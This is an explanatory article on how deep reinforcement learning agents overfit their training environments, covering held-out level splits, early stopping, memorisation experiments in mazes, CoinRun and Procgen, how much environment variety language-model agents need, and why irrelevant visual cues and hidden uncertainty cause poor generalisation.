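# Memorisation and generalisation in deep reinforcement learning: overfitting to training environments and early stopping on held-out ones

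## What does it mean for an agent to overfit its training environments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a maze or a video game. The agent receives a numerical reward when things go well and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. An agent usually trains on a limited collection of environments, and it overfits when it adapts to them in ways that do not carry over to new environments of the same kind. An extreme case is an agent that always reaches the exit in the hundred mazes it trained on but wanders around in a new one.

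An agent can overfit by memorisation, which means earning reward by using features peculiar to particular training environments. Suppose only one training maze has a long corridor along its top edge, and the exit in that maze is to the left. An agent that learns to go left whenever it sees a long top corridor will earn reward in that maze, but the rule does not hold for mazes in general.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

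At any moment the environment is in some state, which for the maze means the positions of the walls, the exit and the agent. The agent picks an action, such as a step north. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, perhaps 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from a starting state until the agent reaches the exit or time runs out, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during the episode.

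Training algorithms usually work with a slightly different quantity. They shrink each later reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. When researchers compare trained agents, they mostly drop the discount and report the total reward.

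The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Its value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run performance. For example, a square two steps from the exit gives no reward but has a high value.

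The agent has to learn these values from experience. Each step yields a transition, which is the record of a state, an action, the reward and the next state s′. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the mismatch between the value predicted before the step and the reward received plus the next predicted value:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The standard update, which Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains for beginners, moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards removing that error.

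A policy-gradient method runs the current policy for a while, estimates whether each action led to more or less reward than the value function predicted, and changes the network's parameters to make the better-than-expected actions more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which does this in repeated rounds. PPO uses a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, for example 20%, in any one round. The same objective appears in work on language models, for instance in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), where the policy is the model that produces the text.

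This procedure uses only environments the agent has played. Each time a maze comes up in training, the agent can become more likely to use a trick that works only in that maze, just as it would with a general skill.

### Levels, seeds and contexts

To study overfitting, researchers need many environments of one kind, so they write a generator that builds each environment from a number, called the seed. Each environment built this way is called a level, and the same seed always gives the same level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built for this purpose. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right with obstacles in between, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. There are 2³² seeds. Two disjoint random samples of seeds give two sets of levels with the same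 rules and the same spread of difficulty, but with different layouts. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) later extended the idea to the sixteen games of the Procgen benchmark.

Such a family of levels is formally called a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The contextual version adds a context c, which the environment draws from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and keeps fixed until the episode ends. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the context so that it can determine everything about the environment except the list of available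 actions, including the layout, the dynamics, the reward and how things look to the agent.

For a maze or a CoinRun level, the context is the seed. In other environments, it might be the strength of gravity, the length of a robot's limbs or the lighting, as in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026). Kirk and colleagues also give a medical example in which the context is the patient. A treatment policy then generalises if it works on patients it has never treated.

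An agent's performance can depend heavily on whether it can observe the context. In a toy problem of Biedenkapp's, the action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 exactly when they differ. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot observe the context, no policy does better than choosing at random. This is less of a problem in most game levels, because the screen shows much of what the seed determines.

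Murphy distinguishes generalising across environments from generalising across states within one environment. An agent on an unfamiliar square of a familiar maze has to generalise across states. Overfitting to environments is a failure to generalise across environments, so it appears when the maze itself is unfamiliar.

### The generalisation gap

Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π on the level with context c, and suppose that training uses N levels with contexts c₁ to c_N. Then

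$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i), \qquad J_{\text{gen}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[R(\pi, c)\big]$$

$$\text{generalisation gap} = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{gen}}(\pi)$$

J_train is the agent's mean return over the training levels, and J_gen is its mean return over the whole distribution of levels that the generator can produce. Training raises J_train, but the designer usually wants a high J_gen. Nobody can compute J_gen exactly, because that would require playing every level, so researchers estimate it by the mean return on held-out levels, which never contribute to the agent's updates.

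For a policy fixed before the training levels are sampled from p(c), J_train is an unbiased but noisy estimate of J_gen. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the noise can be large when there are few levels. Training also biases the estimate upward, because the optimiser searches for parameters that score well on those N levels in particular and so fits features specific to them as well as any general rules they share. Usaratniwart and colleagues expect that maximising J_train on a limited set will typically leave it far above J_gen, and plain PPO did overfit in their simulated control tasks, where the context changed the physics.

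A small gap between training and held-out return does not show that an agent is good. Kirk and colleagues observe that an agent that presses buttons at random scores equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. The gap is also misleading if the held-out levels are harder or easier than the training levels. They therefore recommend looking at held-out return first and using the gap as a supplement. They also think it can sometimes make sense to prefer an algorithm with lower held-out return and a much smaller gap, since its performance in a new setting should be closer to its performance in training. That argument has some force when the new setting differs in kind from the test levels, but when the new levels come from the same distribution as the test levels, the agent with the higher held-out return is better.

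### Training, validation and test sets

Holding data out is a practice from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked "dog" or "cat". Practitioners divide the examples into three non-overlapping sets. They adjust the model's parameters on the training set, use the validation set to choose among versions of the model, and keep the test set for the end, to report how well the chosen version does. The test set has to be separate because choosing is a weak form of fitting. The version that scores best out of fifty on the validation set owes its score partly to luck, so that score tends to overstate how well it does on new examples.

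Early stopping is one use of the validation set. During training, the error on the training examples keeps falling, while the error on the validation examples falls for a time and may then rise. The simplest rule is to check the validation error every few passes through the data, stop as soon as it is higher than at the last check, and keep the previous version of the model. Because validation error fluctuates, practical rules allow a number of bad checks, called the patience, before ending the run.

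All of this carries over to reinforcement learning if one holds out levels instead of data points. A supervised dataset exists before training begins, whereas Plaat stresses that a reinforcement learning agent generates its own examples by acting. Holding out a tenth of the recorded transitions would therefore test the agent on the same mazes it trained in. Instead, the training, validation and test sets are disjoint sets of level seeds, and one measures validation return by having the agent play the validation levels with learning switched off.

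Overfitting can be measured with a small addition to a standard training system. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) took a system in which many parallel workers train one network, and added a test worker. It repeatedly fetched the latest weights and played separate test mazes with them, but never sent an update back. This let them plot training and test curves side by side, as researchers had done in supervised learning for decades.

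### Why reinforcement learning went without the split

Part of the reason is how the problem is formally defined. In the classic formulation, an agent learns continually in a single MDP and tries to gather as much reward as possible there. Zhang and colleagues explain that this set-up has no separate testing stage, so researchers commonly reported the score from the training environment. That is the right score for some purposes, such as evaluating a heating controller that only has to work in one building. It is misleading when people read it as evidence of general skill.

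Atari video games were for years the leading benchmark, yet an agent could score well on many of them by memorisation. An algorithm called Brute searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses and replays it without looking at the screen. Zhang and colleagues report that, in results from 2015, Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

The custom also affected which methods people tried. Supervised learning uses regularisation techniques to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues remark in the CoinRun paper that deep reinforcement learning seldom used them, presumably because they offered no visible benefit when the training and test environments were identical, which makes the gap between training and test performance zero by construction.

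Whiteson and colleagues proposed evaluating agents on multiple environments in 2011. Several studies in 2018, including CoinRun and the maze experiments, used separate training and test levels. But in 2021, Kirk and colleagues wrote that much current research still evaluated policies on exactly the environment they were trained on.

### Three problems with one name

Researchers use the word "overfitting" for at least three different problems, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

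An agent overfits to a set of environments when its policy does well on the training levels and worse on new levels from the same generator.

A value function can also overfit the transitions collected so far. Many algorithms store transitions and train on them repeatedly. If the store is small and there are many updates, the network can learn to predict values accurately for the stored transitions but badly for fresh ones, even from the same level. The title of *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023) refers to this kind of overfitting. It can ruin learning even in a single fixed environment, where there are no new levels to generalise to.

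Researchers can also overfit their own choices to a benchmark. They try out algorithms, network sizes and settings, and keep what scores well on the games everyone uses. This can happen even if no single agent memorises anything. When Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two rival algorithms on 49 Atari games, they ran the rivals with settings tuned to maximise performance on that benchmark. This was fair to the rivals, but scores obtained this way are a weaker guide to performance on tasks other than Atari. Whiteson and colleagues called the general problem evaluation overfitting. A clean split between training and test levels does not prevent it if researchers keep consulting the test levels while they design the next algorithm.

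### A gap without overtraining

Overfitting to environments covers two situations that are easy to confuse. A generalisation gap means that held-out return is lower than training return. Overtraining is the stronger case, in which held-out return falls as training continues. The invented figures below are for two agents in a game with a maximum return of 10. Both agents have the same training curve, and each has four checkpoints, which are copies of its parameters saved at different points in training.

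| Training steps (millions) | Training return, A and B | Held-out return, A | Gap, A | Held-out return, B | Gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

Agent A has overfitted, with a final gap of 3.4, but it is not overtrained, because its held-out return rises and then levels off. Stopping at 100 million steps would have saved half the computation without making the agent any better. Agent B is overtrained. Its held-out return peaks at 6.0 at 50 million steps and then drops to 4.1, so the checkpoint from the peak scores 1.9 points more on new levels than the final agent.

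Held-out return is the quantity to watch. Training return is the same for both agents, so it cannot separate the two cases. A widening gap between training and held-out return is not enough to separate them either, because A's gap grows at every checkpoint although its held-out return never falls. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap would select the agent from 10 million steps, which is the worst in both runs.

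Real agents show both patterns, sometimes within one set of experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, a few agents with small training sets showed over-training, while many others had a stable test return throughout very long training.

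## How much can an agent memorise, and how many training levels make it generalise?

Zhang and colleagues' mazes are small grids that hold five objects. Two objects are worth +1 each, two are worth −1 each, and the fifth, a key, is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 if it has not taken the key after 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. The best possible return is therefore 2.1 in every maze. An untrained agent that moves at random has a negative expected return, mostly because it runs out of time.

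Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of each of three maze types. Basic is an empty 9×9 room, Blocks is a 13×13 room with eight single-square obstacles, and Tunnel is a 13×13 room with internal walls that form corridors. Training return reached the optimum in all cases, so it did not indicate how well the agents would do on other levels. Test return rose with the number of training levels and was lower for harder maze types. In Tunnel mazes, training and test returns came close only with more than 1,000 training levels.

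With ten training levels, agents did badly on new mazes of every type. One agent trained on ten Tunnel mazes could collect the maximum reward in a training maze in about 30 steps. In a new maze, it took the object next to its starting point and then stayed in that corner, bumping into walls until time ran out.

### The random-reward test

Zhang and colleagues tested how much agents can memorise by making the rewards arbitrary, so that an agent could earn them only by memorising. There was some reason to expect that agents could not memorise very much. The networks in deep reinforcement learning were usually smaller than those in supervised learning, and an agent sees many different states within each level, so there was perhaps too much experience for the network to store.

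In each training level, the sign of each object's reward flips with probability p, independently of the other objects. The level's seed determines the flips, so an object's reward is the same every time the agent returns to that level. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum return at 2.1 and discarded levels in which every object was harmful. They left the test levels unchanged.

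At p = 0.5, an object's type is unrelated to its value. The agent can pick the right objects only by recognising the level, for example from the objects' positions, and repeating what earned reward there before, so high training return must come from memorisation. Good test return is impossible by design, because nothing in training indicates which objects are valuable in an ordinary maze.

The table gives results for Basic mazes, with training return before the slash and test return after it. For each setting, the researchers ran 20 training jobs and averaged the three with the highest training return.

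| Training levels | p | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Larger convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.1 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.1 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.1 / −0.4 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.1 / −0.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 / −0.4 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.1 / −0.4 |
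| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 / −0.2 | 2.0 / −0.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 / −0.1 | 1.2 / −0.1 | 1.6 / 0.1 |

With random rewards and 1,000 levels, all three kinds of network earned 2.0 out of 2.1 in training. Each maze has five objects, so they had to store roughly 5,000 arbitrary reward signs. The standard convolutional network reached its limit by 10,000 levels, where it earned only 1.2 in training. That was still far above its test return of −0.1, so it had memorised a good deal.

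At p = 0.2, where the ordinary rule still holds for most objects, going from 1,000 to 10,000 training levels lowered the convolutional network's training return from 2.0 to 1.6 but raised its test return from 1.1 to 1.5. Presumably the network could memorise most of the exceptions in 1,000 levels but not in 10,000, so training pushed it towards the rule that works in most mazes.

An agent can also memorise one part of a task and generalise in another. When Zhang and colleagues looked at individual episodes, they found that agents trained on many levels with random rewards had learned to move around mazes in general but had memorised which objects to collect. The agent trained on ten Tunnel levels had not even learned to move around.

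Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They divided the state space into three regions and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for a given seed. An agent with a single training seed learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, the agent could not memorise all the random rewards and learned the true reward instead, except when the researchers randomised every region, which left no true signal to learn.

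### Why the type of network matters

A fully connected network has separate weights for each input position, so it must learn about an object at each position largely separately. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. This helps in the ordinary mazes, where an object has the same value wherever it lies, but it helps less when rewards are random, because an object's value then depends on the level.

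In the ordinary mazes, both kinds of network achieved perfect return on the training levels, but the convolutional network did better on new levels at every training-set size. With 1,000 training levels, it scored 2.0 on new levels, while the other network scored 1.6.

The larger convolutional network memorised more random rewards than the fully connected network, with a training return of 1.6 against 1.3 at 10,000 levels, yet it still generalised better in ordinary mazes. So the capacity to memorise does not by itself determine whether an agent will generalise. It also matters whether the network's structure fits the regularities of the task, which Zhang and colleagues call a match of inductive bias.

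### How many levels CoinRun takes

The maze study used four training-set sizes. Cobbe and colleagues used nine for the platform game CoinRun. Eight sets had between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was unbounded, so practically every episode was a new level. They trained every agent with PPO for 256 million steps, without the regularisation methods that they tested separately. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and measured each final score over 10,000 episodes.

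They did this with two convolutional networks, a three-layer one from earlier work on Atari games and a deeper one from a training system called IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, with training before the slash and test after it.

| Training levels | Three-layer network | IMPALA network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
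| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 84.0 | 98.1 / 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the three-layer network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The IMPALA network needed far fewer levels to generalise. At 4,000, the gap between its training and test performance was under 2 percentage points, against almost 12 for the smaller network. But with 100 levels, both networks did equally badly on the test, at about 67%.

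In these curves, a larger training set means both more variety and less repetition of each level, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The agent with unbounded levels met about two million of them, or roughly 128 steps per level. If episodes were about as long for the other agents, an agent with 100 levels played each one some 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times.

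The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find the goal of a maze up to 25 squares wide while seeing only the 9×9 patch around itself. Cobbe and colleagues report a sizeable gap between training and test performance even with 20,000 training levels. With 16,000 levels, the agents solved 99.2% of training mazes and 87.5% of new ones. With 32,000, they solved 93.1% of new mazes, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000. The task requires memory, so the network included a recurrent component, which carries information from one step to the next. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that this component might partly explain the poor generalisation.

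### Sixteen games, and why training return can rise

Results from two or three games may not hold for others, so Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on the sixteen games of the Procgen benchmark, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million training steps. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

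The experiment also confirmed an odd pattern from the earlier work, as training return rose in many Procgen games once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, performance on the training examples tends to fall as the set grows, because a larger set is usually harder to fit.

The clearest figures come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun in which the agent explores a large level and collects several coins. Agents trained on 100 levels had a training return of 14.0. Training return fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. Test return rose throughout, from 2.2 with 100 levels to 8.9 with 1,600 and 15.2 with 409,600.

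Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set of levels contains many easy ones, where an agent can learn a skill that helps it get its first rewards on harder levels. This only helps an agent that generalises within its training set, because the skill has to carry over between levels.

Results from training on a single hard level also fit this explanation. In eight of the games, the researchers hand-picked a level on which random play almost never finds a reward. PPO agents trained only on that level had an average return of zero after 200 million steps. Other levels would have taught them to move and avoid obstacles, but on this one they never received a reward to learn from. Repeating one level can therefore prevent learning altogether, rather than lead to memorisation, when rewards are hard to find.

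Training on CoinRun-Platforms had not fully converged after two billion steps, so the figures may partly reflect how fast agents learn from level sets of different sizes. Agents with unrestricted levels eventually reached a score of about 20 after roughly six billion steps.

### A fixed sequence of levels

Many Atari games always begin the same way and get harder as the player advances. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this in Procgen by putting the levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on the first level, the agent moved on whenever it completed a level, and one failure ended the episode. The number of levels was unlimited, but agents rarely got past the twentieth.

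In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves looked like steady progress. Cobbe and colleagues tested them on a random sequence of levels from the same generator, with the same rules. Performance collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

The agents practised on only a handful of the generator's levels, so the total number did not matter here. When the order of levels is fixed, an agent also practises the early ones far more than the later ones. The score in such a game can therefore rise because the agent has memorised a slightly longer stretch of the game.

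### From one level to a whole generator

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested agents trained on very few levels, using games with hand-designed levels. In their version of *Zelda*, the player takes a key to a door while avoiding enemies. An agent trained only on the first level, called level 0, scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 there, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four hand-designed levels. A player pressing buttons at random did better on three of those four.

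Training on levels 0 to 3 together gave high scores on all four. On level 4, the agent scored 1.91, well above the random player's 0.18 but far below the maximum of 8. Training on four levels therefore helped the agent generalise, but only a little.

The researchers then gave agents a newly generated level in every episode, so there was no fixed set to memorise. These agents generalised to new levels from the same generator, but not always to the hand-made ones. In *Frogs*, a game about crossing roads and rivers, agents that trained on levels of gradually increasing difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the hand-made ones. Justesen and colleagues call this overfitting to the distribution of generated levels. This differs from the generalisation gap, which compares levels from one distribution, and training on more levels from the same generator would probably not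 solve it.

### Why simple control tasks need so few levels

In Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's control tasks, a seed sets only the starting conditions. About ten training seeds were enough for agents to generalise in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link arm, and five were enough in Thrower, where the agent throws a ball into a randomly placed box.

A small change to Thrower sharply raised the number of training seeds agents needed to generalise. When the researchers placed five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one to aim for, agents overfitted even with 100 seeds. Overfitting also depended on the form of the input. In the pole-balancing task, agents given the position and velocity as four numbers did not overfit, while agents given pictures of the same task did.

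They also built a task from photographs and handwritten digits, in which the agent uncovers a hidden image piece by piece and tries to classify it. A generalisation gap remained even with 10,000 training images. The authors suggest that agents generalise easily in standard simulators because these contain little noise and few misleading patterns, whereas natural images contain plenty of both.

### What has changed since 2019

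These level counts all come from older experiments with small networks that started from random parameters and each learned one game or task. They show that an agent can need thousands of levels, but they don't establish 10,000 as a target for a different task or a modern network.

Procgen researchers now generally train on a fixed number of levels so that they can compare algorithms. Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 levels at the hard setting, which is near the point where generalisation begins, and 200 at the easy setting. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows this protocol, training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on all later ones.

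*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) warns that the gap between training and held-out scores does not show whether an agent beats random play on new levels, since an agent can have a large gap and still do much better than random. The paper compares agents with the random floor, which is the return of a uniformly random policy on the same levels. In Heist, a game about collecting keys and opening locks, agents scored 6.94 on training levels, where the floor was 3.54, and 3.00 on held-out levels, where it was 3.15. They scored nearly twice the floor on training levels, with no measurable benefit on new ones.

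Much of the newer work varies the kind of environment the agent sees as well as the number. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compares navigation agents trained in one scene with agents trained in four. Training in more scenes helped the agents in new scenes, but made them worse at routes they had already practised and at new combinations of start and goal. The paper suggests that similar start and goal positions may call for different routes in different scenes, which confuses the agent's memory of each.

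In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), researchers trained robot policies either on up to 16 scenes with the same object or on up to eight objects with one scene each. They tested both groups on unseen scenes and on unseen objects. Adding objects was more effective overall, but they recommend adding the kind of variety the robot will face.

### More problems or more kinds of problem?

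Research on language models separates these two kinds of variety more sharply. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained language models on puzzles that programs generate and check. They call each program an environment. For example, one program might produce arrays to sort, and another Sudoku grids to fill in. Each environment corresponds to a level generator, and each puzzle to a level.

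Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these programs, with the same training set-up each time. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other programs. Every model's accuracy rose with the number of training programs. Even a single program can produce endless new problems, so the models trained on one program had plenty of data but too few kinds of problem.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers on the difference. They trained language-model agents that write code, browse websites and use apps, and increased one ingredient of the training data at a time. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks, and fitted the curve

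$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

D is the amount of the ingredient, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, shrinks as D grows. The last column of the table follows from the formula, since doubling D multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−α).

| What increases | Exponent α | Cut in reducible loss from doubling it |
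|---|---|---|
| Seeds that change only the content of an environment | 0.07 | 5% |
| Repeated attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Different tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Different tools, rules or ways of checking answers | 0.28 | 18% |
| Different worlds, such as new code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 26% |

In software tasks, He and colleagues compared two sets of 64 training environments, again holding the amount of computation fixed. Agents trained on 64 variants of a single repository solved 18.0% of tasks in unseen repositories, while agents trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. The improvement therefore came from the variety of repositories.

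Extra seeds help only a little here, far less than in Procgen, because the tests differ. Procgen tests agents on new layouts, and each new training seed produces one. In the software and app tasks, He and colleagues tested agents in worlds the agents had never seen, and more content from familiar worlds is poor preparation for that. The researchers also stress that the ranking of the exponents is more reliable than their exact values.

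Adding new environments brings diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) reports results for agents trained on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 tool-use environments. Their average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with large gains up to 500 environments and smaller ones after that. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85, but that evidence is weaker because the second increase was smaller than the first.

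### When a few examples are enough

Language models can train on the same problems many more times before overfitting than the maze results would suggest. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested this on mathematics by keeping the total amount of training fixed while drawing the problems from smaller and smaller sets. Test performance did not fall significantly when each problem appeared 25 times, but the models clearly overfitted at 100 repetitions. *Prompt replay* (2026) allowed the same problem to return every other training step and, to the researchers' surprise, found no overfitting.

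*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) uses the smallest possible training set, a single mathematics problem. Accuracy on test problems still improved. After millions of attempts, the model overfit the training problem and mixed the correct calculation with long unintelligible text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained normal and accurate.

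The contrast probably comes from what each model can already do when training starts. A maze agent begins with random parameters, so everything it can do comes from its training mazes. A language model has already learned much mathematics from text, and practice on a single problem may be enough to make it use that ability more reliably. This would also explain why variety still matters so much in the experiments with new puzzles, repositories and apps, where the model has more left to learn.

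## Why does a policy that is optimal on the training levels fail on new ones?

Training favours the policy with the highest return on the training levels, which may not be the policy that does best on levels in general. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) compares the result to speed-running, where a player who has memorised a game level races through it. In CoinRun, for example, an agent may take a running jump because it has learned that the landing spot in that level is safe, but the same jump can be fatal on a new level.

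They trained one agent on 500 CoinRun levels and another on an unlimited supply, with a reward of 10 for the coin. On the 500 levels, the first agent averaged 9.74 and the second 9.14. On new levels, they scored 7.47 and 9.05. The second agent generalised better but did slightly worse on the training levels. It was also more cautious there, taking about 5 more steps to reach the coin in episodes of roughly 45 to 50 steps, though this difference varied widely between levels.

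Bertran and colleagues also derive a limit on the expected size of the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{gen}}(\pi)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{N}\, I(\text{levels};\pi)}$$

N is the number of training levels, and C is a constant such that returns lie between −C/2 and C/2. I is the mutual information, which measures how much information the learned policy contains about which levels were in the training set. The gap must be small if there are many levels, or if training on any other sample of levels would have produced a similar policy. The formula does not describe how a policy comes to depend on its training levels, but researchers have identified several ways.

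### Irrelevant cues

An agent can base its actions on features that correlate with reward in the training levels but have no effect on the task. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earns reward by moving right. They trained agents on 47 levels and used saliency maps to highlight the parts of the image that most affected the agents' choices. These included the scoreboard, the timer, clouds and background textures.

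The timer is useful in training because the levels never change, so an agent that repeats the same run is at the same place whenever the timer shows the same number. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. With the scoreboard covered by a black rectangle during training, reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Test reward was still far below 5,000, so the scoreboard was probably only a small part of the problem.

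To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only the agent's view changes between levels. The underlying state s, the rewards and the physics stay the same. In level θ, the agent observes

$$o_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function f represents the state the same way in every level, like the image of the game character. The function g_θ represents the state in a way specific to level θ, like a background that scrolls as the character advances. The function h combines the two outputs, in these experiments by placing them side by side.

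Their simplest task shows why training does not remove the irrelevant part. The best action is a fixed matrix P times the state. Both views are also matrix products, f(s) = W_c s and g_θ(s) = W_θ s, and the matrices satisfy WᵀW = I, so multiplying a view by the matching Wᵀ recovers the state. Now suppose the agent trains on a single level θ and learns the policy

$$a = \alpha\, P W_c^{\top} f(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P W_\theta^{\top} g_\theta(s)$$

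In level θ, both terms recover the state correctly, so the agent takes the best action, Ps, whatever the value of α. If α = 1, the agent uses only the shared view and is optimal in every level. With any other α, it relies partly on W_θ, which gives a scrambled state in a level with a different matrix. Since all these policies have the same training return, maximising that return does not favour the one that generalises.

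Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this task, gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves a generalisation gap. In the full version, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. The construction may also explain why more training levels help, since a policy that relies on g then has to work with many different matrices at once.

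Song and colleagues also tested agents with f removed, so that they could succeed only by memorising each level's g. A small convolutional network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorise 2 but not 5, and an enlarged version could not memorise even 2. When f was visible, the larger networks generalised better. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger convolutional network memorised more when rewards in mazes were random. Song and colleagues suggest that larger networks may help mostly with this observational kind of overfitting.

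If this explanation is right, hiding or randomising the irrelevant cues should close the gap. That would work in the synthetic tasks, because f contains everything the agent needs and one policy is optimal in every level. It is not enough when the relevant part of a new level is also unfamiliar. An agent in a new maze may ignore the wall colours and still not know which corridor leads to the exit.

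### Hidden uncertainty

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is optimal there. In a new zoo, it might read the unfamiliar map correctly only, say, 80% of the time, and looking through the windows would be better. But training doesn't favour looking, because it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

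The map is a relevant cue because it shows exactly where the otters are. But training in a limited number of zoos does not teach the robot to read every map, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from the robot even though the map shows it.

In a smaller example, an exit lies behind one of three doors, and each training level has its own background colour. The agent learns which door goes with which colour and always picks correctly in training. When it meets a new colour, each door is equally likely to be right. If it picks a wrong door, nothing on the screen changes and it can try again.

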